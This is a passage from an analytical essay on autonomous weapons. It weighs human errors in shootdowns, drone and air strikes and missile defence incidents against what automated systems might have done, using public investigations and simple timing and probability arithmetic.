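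The calculation from the first section shows that the cut-off for firing should have been high. If firing might kill 290 people on an airliner and holding fire might kill 37 on a ship, firing leads to fewer expected deaths only when an attack is more than 89 per cent likely. Rogers could not have known how many people were on board, but he knew that airliners used the corridor. In the month before, American ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The crew therefore had reason to expect a military aircraft, but much less reason to expect an attack, because the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February.

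The chance of an attack was probably far below 89 per cent, even though the gunfight made one more likely than on an ordinary day and Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April. The crew may have made the same mistake as the naval officers in the 1993 experiment, who paid too little attention to how common each kind of aircraft was. A machine could avoid this mistake if its designers gave it good figures for how often aircraft attack, but someone would have to collect those figures first.

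At least one captain that morning, Commander David Carlson of the Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. His ship was about 18 miles away and had no Aegis system. According to Cox, he aimed its missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter react, but it did not react. He also noticed that it was climbing steadily and not emitting an F-14's radar signals. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading straight for his ship. Carlson kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. His confidence in that ship's radar may have kept a correct human judgment from reaching Rogers.

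An officer on Rogers's own crew correctly warned him that the contact was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but the crew went on treating the contact as an F-14.

### How design and automation shaped the error

The system's designers may share the blame for the shootdown with its operators. In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces the confusion over altitude to the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, wanted the display to show how fast a contact's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. So even in battle, operators had to compare altitude readings from different times to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

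Ding blames the "waterfall" method of procuring software. The military fixes the requirements at the start, the contractor builds the system in a sequence of steps, and its users try it only near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive. Jaffe recalled that RCA would send the Navy a specification and get one meeting of a few hours. The testing of Aegis was also weak. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report that listed many limitations in the tests, based on interviews it had finished before the disaster. Crews could often predict roughly when a test threat would appear and from which direction.

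Part of this account depends on Jaffe's memory of old arguments with his boss, but the official reviewers recommended similar changes. The large screen in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time, and Fogarty wanted an option to display it there. He also wanted the IFF equipment to follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Crowe suggested that the screen show whether a contact was ascending or descending. These changes would have made the crew's mistakes less likely while leaving the decision with them.

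This weakens the inference from the Vincennes crew to people in general. An error rate for the crew would partly reflect how good the ship's displays were, and better displays might lower it a great deal. But Ding's argument doesn't support letting the machine decide alone, because the same contractors, working in the same way, would have written the software that decided when to fire.

Bode and Watts also think that blaming the operators is too simple, but their main concern is what automation has left for people to do. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and argue that, over several decades, operators have gone from controlling these systems to passively supervising them. They conclude that operators now have few tasks, but impossibly complex ones. To exercise real control, an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening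 around it and be able to question its output. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems they catalogued can attack a target about six seconds after detecting it, which leaves the operator almost no time to question the output.

On this view, human errors are a poor argument for more automation, because automation has already taken away much of what people need to judge well. The argument is convincing for weapons that fire within six seconds, but it fits the Vincennes less well. The crew had minutes to decide, and they erred by failing to use accurate information that Aegis was displaying, rather than by deferring to it too much.

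The point does apply to the Vincennes in one respect. Fogarty considered visual identification the only sure way to tell an airliner from a hostile aircraft, and observed that naval weapons could often reach further and react faster than sensors could evaluate a contact. With long-range missiles, the crew could decide whether to fire at an aircraft they knew only as a symbol and some numbers, and perhaps had to if an attacker was approaching.

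### Four later shootdowns

People can misidentify a target even when they see it. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and mistook them for Iraqi ones. The crew of an American radar aircraft had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly but did not stop the attack.

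The pilots plainly made an error, but their IFF equipment also failed to reliably identify the Black Hawks as friendly. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the area in one mode, and in another the lead pilot received only a momentary friendly reply. A weapon that attacked any aircraft without a steady friendly reply would have fired too. In any case, no fighter of the time could have made the decision by itself, so this incident fails the counterfactual test.

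The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better than a person. An Iranian Tor-M1 missile system hit the airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iranian investigators, the missile crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which had just left Tehran's airport, therefore looked like a target approaching the city. The operator could not reach his command post and fired without the required authorisation.

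Other governments whose citizens died have criticised Iran's account as inadequate. If it is accurate, the machine's reading of the aircraft's heading was wrong, and letting the machine act alone would not have corrected it. The operator would not have launched at that moment if they had obeyed the rule requiring approval. The shooting down of Flight 752 was therefore a lethal human error that supports requiring human approval, at least when the approver is not the operator at the launcher.

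In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected. The Navy's investigation faulted the captain's decision and his poor awareness of the situation, but also found problems with the systems that should have shown which aircraft were friendly. Experienced crews with modern equipment still make such errors, but removing the crew might not have prevented this one. Aegis acting alone would also have fired if its settings had treated a missing or unreliable friendly identification as enough to make the jet a target.

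The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 1 March 2026 is even harder to judge. US Central Command attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences, while press accounts pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. A missile battery and a fighter use different sensors and automate different parts of the decision. Nobody can apply the counterfactual test without knowing which weapon fired and what it showed its operator about the American jets.

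First accounts of a shootdown can also be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first told the public Flight 655 had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty's inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475. The correction depended heavily on the Aegis tapes, and an investigator with only the crew's memories may never be able to make one.

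### What a list of shootdowns leaves out

The biggest gap in the record is correct decisions to hold fire. Carlson's decision is on record mainly because another captain, looking at the same aircraft, wrongly decided to fire. The day before the Vincennes fired, the cruiser USS Halsey warned two Iranian aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz, and they turned away.

The list also leaves out mistakes that nearly killed people. In June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight landing at Dubai to change course. The pilot obeyed and almost collided with another airliner. A full count of human errors would include this one, although nobody fired a shot, as well as the times when a crew should have fired but didn't.

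Even for the Gulf in 1988, where the records are unusually good, the error rate depends on the choice of denominator. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a single week that July. Wrongful engagements look extremely rare if the one shootdown is divided by all the airliners that American ships could have attacked, but much more common if it is divided by the 150 challenges of the month before. The most useful denominator would be the number of harmless aircraft that flew towards a ship in battle and did not answer its warnings. Fogarty does not give that number, which is probably small.

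## Errors people have made in strikes on the ground

People who attack targets on the ground often have far more time than the crew of the Vincennes did. They may watch a car for hours or keep a building on a target list for years. But civilians and fighters use the same roads and the same kinds of buildings, so attackers can't always tell them apart by watching longer.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

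On 29 August 2021 a missile from an American drone hit a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians. One was the driver, an aid worker called Zemari Ahmadi. Seven were children, five of them aged seven or younger, according to the names and ages that the Center for Civilians in Conflict published. Three days earlier a bomber had killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, and US forces expected another attack before the evacuation ended.

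Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, interviewed 29 people about the strike, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his main findings. The team in Qatar that ran the operation had intelligence linking a Corolla to particular places, and it followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. The team saw him stop at a suspected Islamic State location and saw a computer bag change hands. Because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, this looked like preparation for another attack. Said thought that the intelligence was probably sound but that the team had wrongly linked it to that car and that house.

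He blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Over eight hours, a small bias can lead to a large error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first intelligence implies a 1 in 100 chance that the car is carrying a bomb. The team then sees six ambiguous acts, each 1.2 times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker. Weighed correctly, these acts raise the chance to about 3 per cent, but if the team treats each one as three times as likely from a bomber, it ends up 88 per cent sure.

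Communication also failed. The support teams operating the aircraft could add context only through a secure chat. Video from two minutes before the launch contained evidence of a child at the compound, but only a careful viewer would have noticed it. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said acknowledging that he had "the luxury of time" to study over several weeks what the strike cell had to judge in hours.

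Said found no violation of the law of war. His full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) objected that he had not shared specific intelligence and that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". Outsiders therefore can't check whether it was reasonable to suspect the Corolla in the first place.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz for half an hour. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reports that the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff.

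The crew meant to hit a compound 450 yards away, which the Taliban had reportedly captured from the Afghan intelligence agency. Spokane Public Radio (2015) reported that the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops in an emergency, so the crew missed their briefing. The briefing would have told them where the hospital was and that it was on the no-strike list, the military's register of protected sites. A computer on board was also malfunctioning.

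General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, called the attack "a tragic but avoidable accident caused primarily by human error" in a briefing covered by KIOS (2015). He said the aircraft had left its planned orbit because of a missile threat, and its targeting system then directed the crew to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had, and chose the hospital. After the aircraft returned to its orbit, the system pointed at the correct compound, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on the no-strike list.

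During the October 2015 strike on the Kunduz trauma center, no troops were close enough to see that the gunship was hitting the wrong building (Bangor Daily News, 2016). U.S. Central Command's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike. CENTCOM Summary Memo* puts the first shots at about 2:08 a.m. and the first calls from the hospital's side to US officials at about 2:19. It was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital, and the message passed through several levels of command. The special forces commander on the ground stopped the attack at about 2:38, so most of the firing took place after those first calls.

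### Lewis's study of American casualty records

Larry Lewis has spent much of his career analysing such errors at CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation that works for the US military. He has also served on the American delegation to the Geneva talks. In *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), he finds that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan were people whom troops had mistaken for fighters. About as many were bystanders whom troops had not seen near a real military target. A machine that never mistook civilians for fighters could therefore still kill bystanders it failed to detect.

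Lewis's figure leaves out civilians killed by the Taliban or Afghan forces, so it is narrower than Trabucco and Heller's claim that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war.

One of his cases resembles the Kabul strike. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours and took it for an enemy force about to attack American troops. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray and ended up about 12 kilometres from the troops. Analysts studying the video elsewhere described it in less alarming terms than the crew did, and told the crew that there were children in the vehicles. That information never reached the ground force, which called in helicopters. Their attack caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people in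 brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles and realised that they might be women.

An earlier study by Lewis compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drones had ten times the rate of incidents with civilian casualties. The study covers one period, and the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions. Lewis blames a complicated command structure and poor sharing of information. The drone crews had excellent cameras and were in no physical danger. Arkin expected robots to do better than humans partly because of similar advantages, but these did not prevent the higher rate among drones.

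The study also shows that a military can calculate how often a type of weapon harms civilians. Lewis wants states to compare these rates for autonomous and other weapons. If autonomous weapons had lower rates, he argues, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might even require their use.

He is more interested in what happens before anyone fires. In 2009 international forces in Afghanistan began to give the risk to civilians more weight in their planning. They placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery and bombing, and they used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or rise in friendly losses. The paper gives no figure for the fall, and much else in the war changed over the same years. The fall is still evidence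 that the human error rate depends a good deal on planning and training, so the standard a machine would have to beat can change.

Lewis concludes that safeguards across the whole targeting process protect civilians better than a rule focused on the person at the trigger. His cases show that this person often fails, but like the list of shootdowns, they mostly leave out attacks that someone rightly refused. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped their attack only after it had begun, but they were the only people in the chain who acted on seeing civilians.

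### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news.ru (2026), summarizing an *Atlantic* article, listed the cause as still unexplained. Most of what is publicly known comes from anonymous officials.

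According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the U.S. military relied on old intelligence. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it that way. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that a football pitch and brightly painted walls were visible by 2018. One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

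The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. It used Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence feeds and helps staff assemble target lists. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these units reviewed the site. Lewis recommends this kind of early review, though the officials were not sure that it would have caught the mistake.

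United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". That failure happened long before the launch, and a sailor who had to approve each Tomahawk would have had little reason to doubt the coordinates.

### Four kinds of error

These strikes went wrong in four ways. People misperceived an object or a place, saw an act correctly but misread the intention behind it, relied on bad or old intelligence, or failed to pass information to the people who needed it. Most of the incidents combine several of these errors. The table includes the grass-cutters in Kunar, whom American soldiers mistook for armed men in 2011.

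| | Misperception | Misread intent | Bad or old intelligence | Failed communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | | Convoy's movements seen as an attack | | Warning about children never reached the ground force |
| Kunar, 2011 | Sickle taken for a gun | Grass-cutting seen as digging a fighting position | | |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Hospital taken for the target compound | | Crew lacked the no-strike list | Calls took 19 minutes to stop the attack |
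| Kabul, 2021 | Child on video missed | Bag seen as part of a bomb plot | Intelligence tied to the wrong car and house | Support teams had only a chat link |
| Minab, 2026 | | | School still listed as a military site | Analyst's note stayed in a separate system |

None of the five passes the counterfactual test, because the United States had no known weapon that could have chosen these targets by itself. It is still useful to ask which errors a more capable machine would prevent.

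Misperception is the kind of error that software has the best prospect of preventing. Software that could reliably recognise a sickle, or a child in a few seconds of video, would help, and it wouldn't get tired after eight hours. Kunduz seems to make a stronger case for automation, because the crew overruled a targeting system that had located the right compound. A gun that could fire only at the coordinates it was given would have hit an empty field at first and the intended compound later, sparing the hospital both times. But a person would still have chosen that gun's target. An autonomous weapon searching for a building that matched a description might have picked the hospital, as the crew did.

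A machine would probably resist confirmation bias better than the strike cell in Kabul, since it could give the sixth ambiguous act the same weight as the first. It would need good figures on how bombers and aid workers behave, and hardly anyone has them. Even with those figures, it might have fired. The airport bombing killed about 180 people, including Afghan civilians. If a second bomb would kill as many and a strike would kill ten, then under the rule from the first section the machine should fire once the chance of a bomb exceeds about 5 per cent. In the earlier example, an unbiased machine puts the chance at only 3 per cent and holds fire. If the first intelligence had suggested a 2 in 100 chance instead of 1 in 100, it would have put the chance at about 6 per cent and fired, killing the family.

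Bad intelligence can mislead an autonomous weapon too. At Minab, a weapon acting alone on the same database would have received the same coordinates for the same supposed naval facility, and perhaps attacked sooner. To do better, it would have needed fresh evidence of its own, for example from a camera and software able to recognise a playground, and permission to abandon the attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes fixed, known targets from moving, uncertain ones, which it considers too difficult for autonomous weapons for now. But fixed targets can also be misidentified. The paper's example of one is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American aircraft bombed in 1999 because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency.

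Better links between machines could prevent some failures of communication. Software could have instantly checked the Kunduz coordinates against the no-strike list, or attached the analyst's note to the Minab file. But removing people could make this kind of error worse. The calls from Kunduz ended the attack, though far too late, because a commander could still order the crew to stop, and an autonomous weapon that had lost its radio link could not have received that order.

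### Machines that warn or hold fire

Several of these errors suggest a different use of the technology, in which a machine may flag problems with an attack but may not start one. Lewis wants militaries to use artificial intelligence to study normal civilian activity and better estimate the harm an attack will do. One of his examples is a bridge near Raqqa, Syria, that an American-led coalition bombed in 2017. The strike reportedly killed no one, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and about 200,000 people lost access to safe water. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

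This answers the part of the critique about wrongful engagements. If machines identify targets better than people do, a military can use them to check targets and still require a person to approve each attack. The attack goes ahead only if the person approves it and the machine doesn't flag a problem. False alarms will block some legitimate attacks. When the target is a building, this usually means a delay while someone checks, but in Kabul a false alarm could have been disastrous if the bomb had been real. The proposal doesn't help a ship's crew who are too slow to approve a shot at an incoming missile, and a second veto there can only add to the missed engagements.

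Warnings also help only if people act on them. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab strike, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the software had already done what it would do under this proposal. A system that kept the target from being released until someone had looked at a recent image would have been harder to ignore, but commanders with 1,000 targets to hit in a day would probably have demanded a way to override it.

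## When a human decision comes too late

When a missile is already on its way, people may die because nobody fired at it in time. How often waiting for a person's decision causes such deaths depends on how many seconds the defenders have and what takes up that time.

### How a close-in gun fires

In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun's search radar detects an object, its computer assesses whether the object is a threat, its tracking radar follows it, and the gun fires until the computer assesses the target as destroyed. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about 21 seconds.

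In manual mode, the system does everything except fire. The computer recommends an attack, and a sailor decides whether to press the button. This is human approval in the strict sense, though the sailor may have little information beyond the recommendation.

Even a short delay matters because Phalanx engages missiles when they are already close. Navy Times (2024) reported that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used it against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship in the Red Sea. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, and one flying at 900 covers it in about two. A sailor who took three seconds to press the button would use half the available time against the slower missile and would be too late against the faster one.

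### Counting the seconds

A crew that sees the missile earlier can decide earlier, but the curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the waves until it is close. A radar *h* metres high can detect a missile *m* metres high from at most roughly 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres away. For a radar on a 20-metre mast and a missile 5 metres above the sea, this is about 28 kilometres. The missile then reaches the ship in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 31 seconds at 900.

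The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Boord and Hoffman use a reaction time of 10 seconds, from detection to launch, in a worked example. The interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. Sea Sparrow, an older ship-defence missile, averages 350 metres per second, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), so it travels 1.75 kilometres in five seconds. Suppose the ship must destroy the incoming missile at least that far away.

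| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From horizon to impact | 92 | 31 |
| Detection, tracking and launch | −10 | −10 |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 | −5 |
| Missile's last 1.75 km | −6 | −2 |
| Left for a person to identify and approve | 71 | 14 |

A trained crew with 71 seconds can check the missile's speed and course, look for a friendly radio reply and approve the shot. With only 14 seconds, someone who is already watching can approve the shot but can't check much first.

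Waiting for approval may also leave no time for a second shot. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, it must approve the first shot within about 53 seconds to have time to fire again at the slower missile. The faster missile leaves no time for a second shot even if the machine launches without human approval.

These figures are based on the radar detecting the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. The National Academies warn that sea-skimming missiles may go undetected until they are very close. If the radar first detected the faster missile at 15 kilometres, even an automatic launch would come slightly too late, and the ship would have to rely on its gun.

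Approval is even harder when several missiles arrive at once. If four fast missiles arrive together and a person needs five seconds for each decision, they can approve only two shots in time. An officer could instead approve fire at everything coming in low and fast from that direction, but this is closer to setting a limit in advance than to approving each attack.

Ousborne considers more automation of sensors, weapons and fire control essential for making ships' defences react faster. Such automation can help keep people in the decision, although the need for speed is usually an argument for removing them. If better software cuts the 10 seconds in the table to four, the crew has 20 seconds instead of 14 to decide about the fast missile.

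### Three attacks that met no defensive fire

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry for the U.S. Navy shows that the crew had much more time than the table shows, because they had been tracking the aircraft since about 20:58.

At 21:03, when the jet was 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked to send it a standard radio warning. The officer in charge of the watch answered, "No, wait." The jet turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed for about two minutes. The jet launched the first missile at 21:07. The ship sent its first warning at 21:08, and the missile hit a minute later.

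No rule on human control kept the Stark from defending itself. Its orders gave commanders a duty to protect their ships and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The sailor who should have operated Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and was still away. The ship's second-in-command stood in the combat information centre for the last five minutes without finding out what was happening. Phalanx was on standby throughout, not even in manual mode.

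Captain Glenn Brindel gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew was switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. He normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship's electronic warfare operator had turned off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him.

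The Stark comes closer to passing the counterfactual test than the shootdowns and ground strikes do, because the ship carried a Phalanx gun with an automatic mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported Sharp's conclusion that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed". But the Phalanx had an intermittent fault, the crew had not test-fired it since March, and the missiles may have approached along the edge of its blind zone. Automatic mode would have given the ship a chance, but nobody can say how good.

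Israel's navy had a similar failure on 14 July 2006, when a Hezbollah missile hit the corvette Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. The ship carried Barak, a system that can shoot down such missiles. The Jerusalem Post reported that an Israeli inquiry found an officer had switched it off an hour before the attack without telling the captain. In the first days after the attack, the navy said the system was off because Israeli aircraft were in the area, according to Greenberg, in *Inquiry*.

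Bad intelligence made switching it off seem safe. That morning, one officer suggested that Hezbollah might have anti-ship missiles, but senior officers dismissed the threat as "imaginary and groundless". Greenberg reported in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that the crew also failed to tell the captain about a fault in a radar for identifying aircraft and missiles.

The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit even with every system working. Crews on two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. A crew asked to approve a shot might well have refused, which supports the critics of requiring human approval. Their mistake doesn't show that Barak would have failed in an automatic mode. But if its settings couldn't distinguish the missile from a returning jet either, automatic fire would have endangered Israeli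 pilots all day.

Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, had no weapon that could shoot down drones, so human control could not have delayed a shot. The base had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or throwing them off course. A drone hit the living quarters on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation, though the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. Four months before the attack, Army Central had denied the base a system that could shoot down drones because the only one available was needed for training in the United States. It also refused a radar that could detect drones better.

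Early reports conflicted on whether anyone had seen the drone. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported that troops had mistaken it for a returning American drone. Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* cited an official's view that it may have flown too low to detect. The Army found that an unknown object had appeared on the radar about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team was following an American drone as it landed. Some of the team later said they had seen two objects and taken them for birds or something too distant to matter.

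Those four minutes were enough to wake people and get many of them to the bunkers, but nobody sounded the alarm. The crew was exhausted from 12-hour shifts and led by an enlisted soldier rather than an officer. The team "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". This doubt about authority may have cost lives, but it applied to sounding an alarm as much as to using a weapon.

An automatic alarm would have been the obvious improvement, since a false alarm would only have disturbed people's sleep. If the base had also had a gun, it would have had little reason to wait for human approval to fire, at least while no crewed aircraft were nearby. Shooting down the American drone by mistake would have killed nobody on board. Under the rule from the first section, firing in that case leads to fewer expected deaths even if an attack is very unlikely.

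Nobody in these attacks asked for permission to fire and got it too late. The closest case is the Stark, where a petty officer had to wait five minutes before he could send a radio message. The attacks do show that crews keep automatic defences off when they fear hitting their own side, and lifting a legal requirement for approval wouldn't remove that fear.

### Mass drone attacks and jammed radio links

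Attackers now send so many drones at once that a crew can have too few people to handle them, even when there is still time to act. The Cipher Brief, in an opinion article published during the 2026 war with Iran, argues that requiring approval for every interception in such an attack can cause more civilian and military casualties. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each attack. The claim is plausible, but the article supports it with reasoning about speed rather than casualty figures.

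Suppose 60 propeller-driven drones are 10 kilometres away and approaching at 50 metres per second. They will arrive in 200 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds for each approval can deal with 20 of them in that time, so the other 40 get through unless there are three operators or one person can approve a whole group.

A country with plenty of trained operators could therefore keep human approval for intercepting slow drones without losing many more lives. But Ukraine is badly short of people. The Cipher Brief reports that its frontline units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30 per cent. Each extra operator assigned to approve interceptions can't do another job that also saves lives.

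Extra operators don't help when jamming cuts the radio link. Semafor reported that Ukrainian drones increasingly select their own targets in that situation, but according to The Cipher Brief, fully autonomous weapons remain rare and most autonomy is used to navigate through jamming or guide the drone over the last stretch. The difference matters for a human control requirement. If an operator picks out a truck and the link fails a few seconds before impact, a person has still approved the attack, though the operator can no longer call it off. If the drone goes on to find and attack a different truck, it does so without anyone's approval.

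In the second case, a drone that needs approval must abort, and how much that matters depends on the drone's purpose. An interceptor that aborts leaves an attacking drone on its way to a barracks or a block of flats, while a strike drone that aborts may only spare an empty truck. Jamming is therefore a much better reason to let interceptors choose their targets than to let strike drones do so.

Protecting operators is another reason for autonomy. Russia's drone unit Rubicon hunts them behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. But Ukraine plans in the near term to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would keep them safer without removing them from the decision. In late 2025 armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days under remote control. Operators who work from far away depend completely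 on the radio link, though, so each successful jamming attack does more damage.

### What weaker requirements already allow

Supporters of human control can answer most of this without giving up the requirement. Human supervision and limits set in advance each let a gun fire at a missile without waiting for permission, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already permits supervised defences like these. E-International Relations (2021) calls Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "relatively uncontroversial", because they work within strict parameters that they can't change and shooting at incoming weapons raises few ethical problems.

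Requiring human control therefore leads to deaths mainly when a person must approve every shot. This argument is strong when the target is a missile or an uncrewed drone with nobody nearby, but weaker when there may be people inside the target.

The Stark's best chance to prevent the attack was to stop the Mirage, a piloted aircraft, before it launched anything. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Nobody has published how many of those flights turned towards an American warship as this one did, but suppose one in ten did. An automatic weapon that shot down all 33 aircraft would have saved 37 sailors and killed 32 pilots who were no threat to American warships. The numbers of lives saved and lost would be close, even before counting the deaths in a war that might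 have followed. A supervising crew could stop such a weapon, but only if they could tell the other 32 flights from the attacker, and nobody on the Stark was looking.

Crowded airspace creates the same difficulty for short-range weapons. The Hanit's officer could have left Barak on automatic if Israeli pilots had stayed out of its range, which a commander can order in advance. But the pilots were flying missions over Lebanon, and keeping them away from the ships would have meant longer routes or fewer flights. Airliners are also hard to keep away from a war that starts under their routes. The crew of the Vincennes decided in haste and shot one down the year after the attack on the Stark.

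Attackers who move among civilians pose an even harder problem. The current version of Phalanx can also fire at small fast boats, and in a busy strait most small boats carry fishermen or traders. But a boat travelling at 20 metres per second takes more than four minutes to cover 5 kilometres, so a crew usually has time to look through a camera, fire a flare and decide whether to shoot.

A car speeding towards a checkpoint leaves a soldier little time to decide whether to shoot. At 15 metres per second, it covers the last 100 metres in under seven seconds, and the driver may be a bomber or a father taking a child to hospital. The soldier may well decide too late or wrongly. A gun in automatic mode would react in time, but the car's speed and direction would be the same in both cases, so the gun would need other information to tell the drivers apart. An automatic steel barrier that rises in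 front of every car that fails to slow down could save lives whoever is driving.

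## Whether machines tell targets apart better than people

Before a weapon fires on a car at a checkpoint, a person or a machine has to recognise the object as a car, work out whether the driver is attacking, and decide whether stopping him is worth the harm to people nearby. A machine may do very well at one of these tasks and be useless at the others.

### Recognition, status and proportionality

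Recognition means putting an object in the right class, such as tank, truck, rifle or child. It is the easiest of these abilities to test, because a researcher can lay out a hundred known objects and count the correct answers.

Judging status or intent is harder. A person may be a fighter, a civilian or a fighter who is trying to surrender, and the objects in view are only weak evidence of which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 men in a valley carry rifles, of whom 20 are fighters and 80 are farmers guarding their animals. A machine that recognises every rifle and attacks whoever holds one kills all 100. A soldier notices only 84 of the rifles, but judges correctly three times out of four whether the man holding one is a fighter. If he attacks everyone he takes for a fighter, he kills about 13 fighters and 17 farmers, so the machine kills almost five times as many farmers even though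 it is better at recognising rifles.

Proportionality is the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage of an attack. Software could do some of the forecasting this requires, such as estimating how many people a blast will kill, and investigators could compare its estimates with later counts. But the value of destroying a bridge on a particular day depends on the commander's plan, and the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths that value can justify. If one experienced officer would accept two deaths and another would accept ten, there is no agreed correct answer to test the software against. Developers could train it to agree with a panel of officers. It might then apply the panel's standard more consistently than a tired officer would, but agreement with the panel couldn't show that its judgment was better than theirs.

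### Maven and an overconfident recogniser

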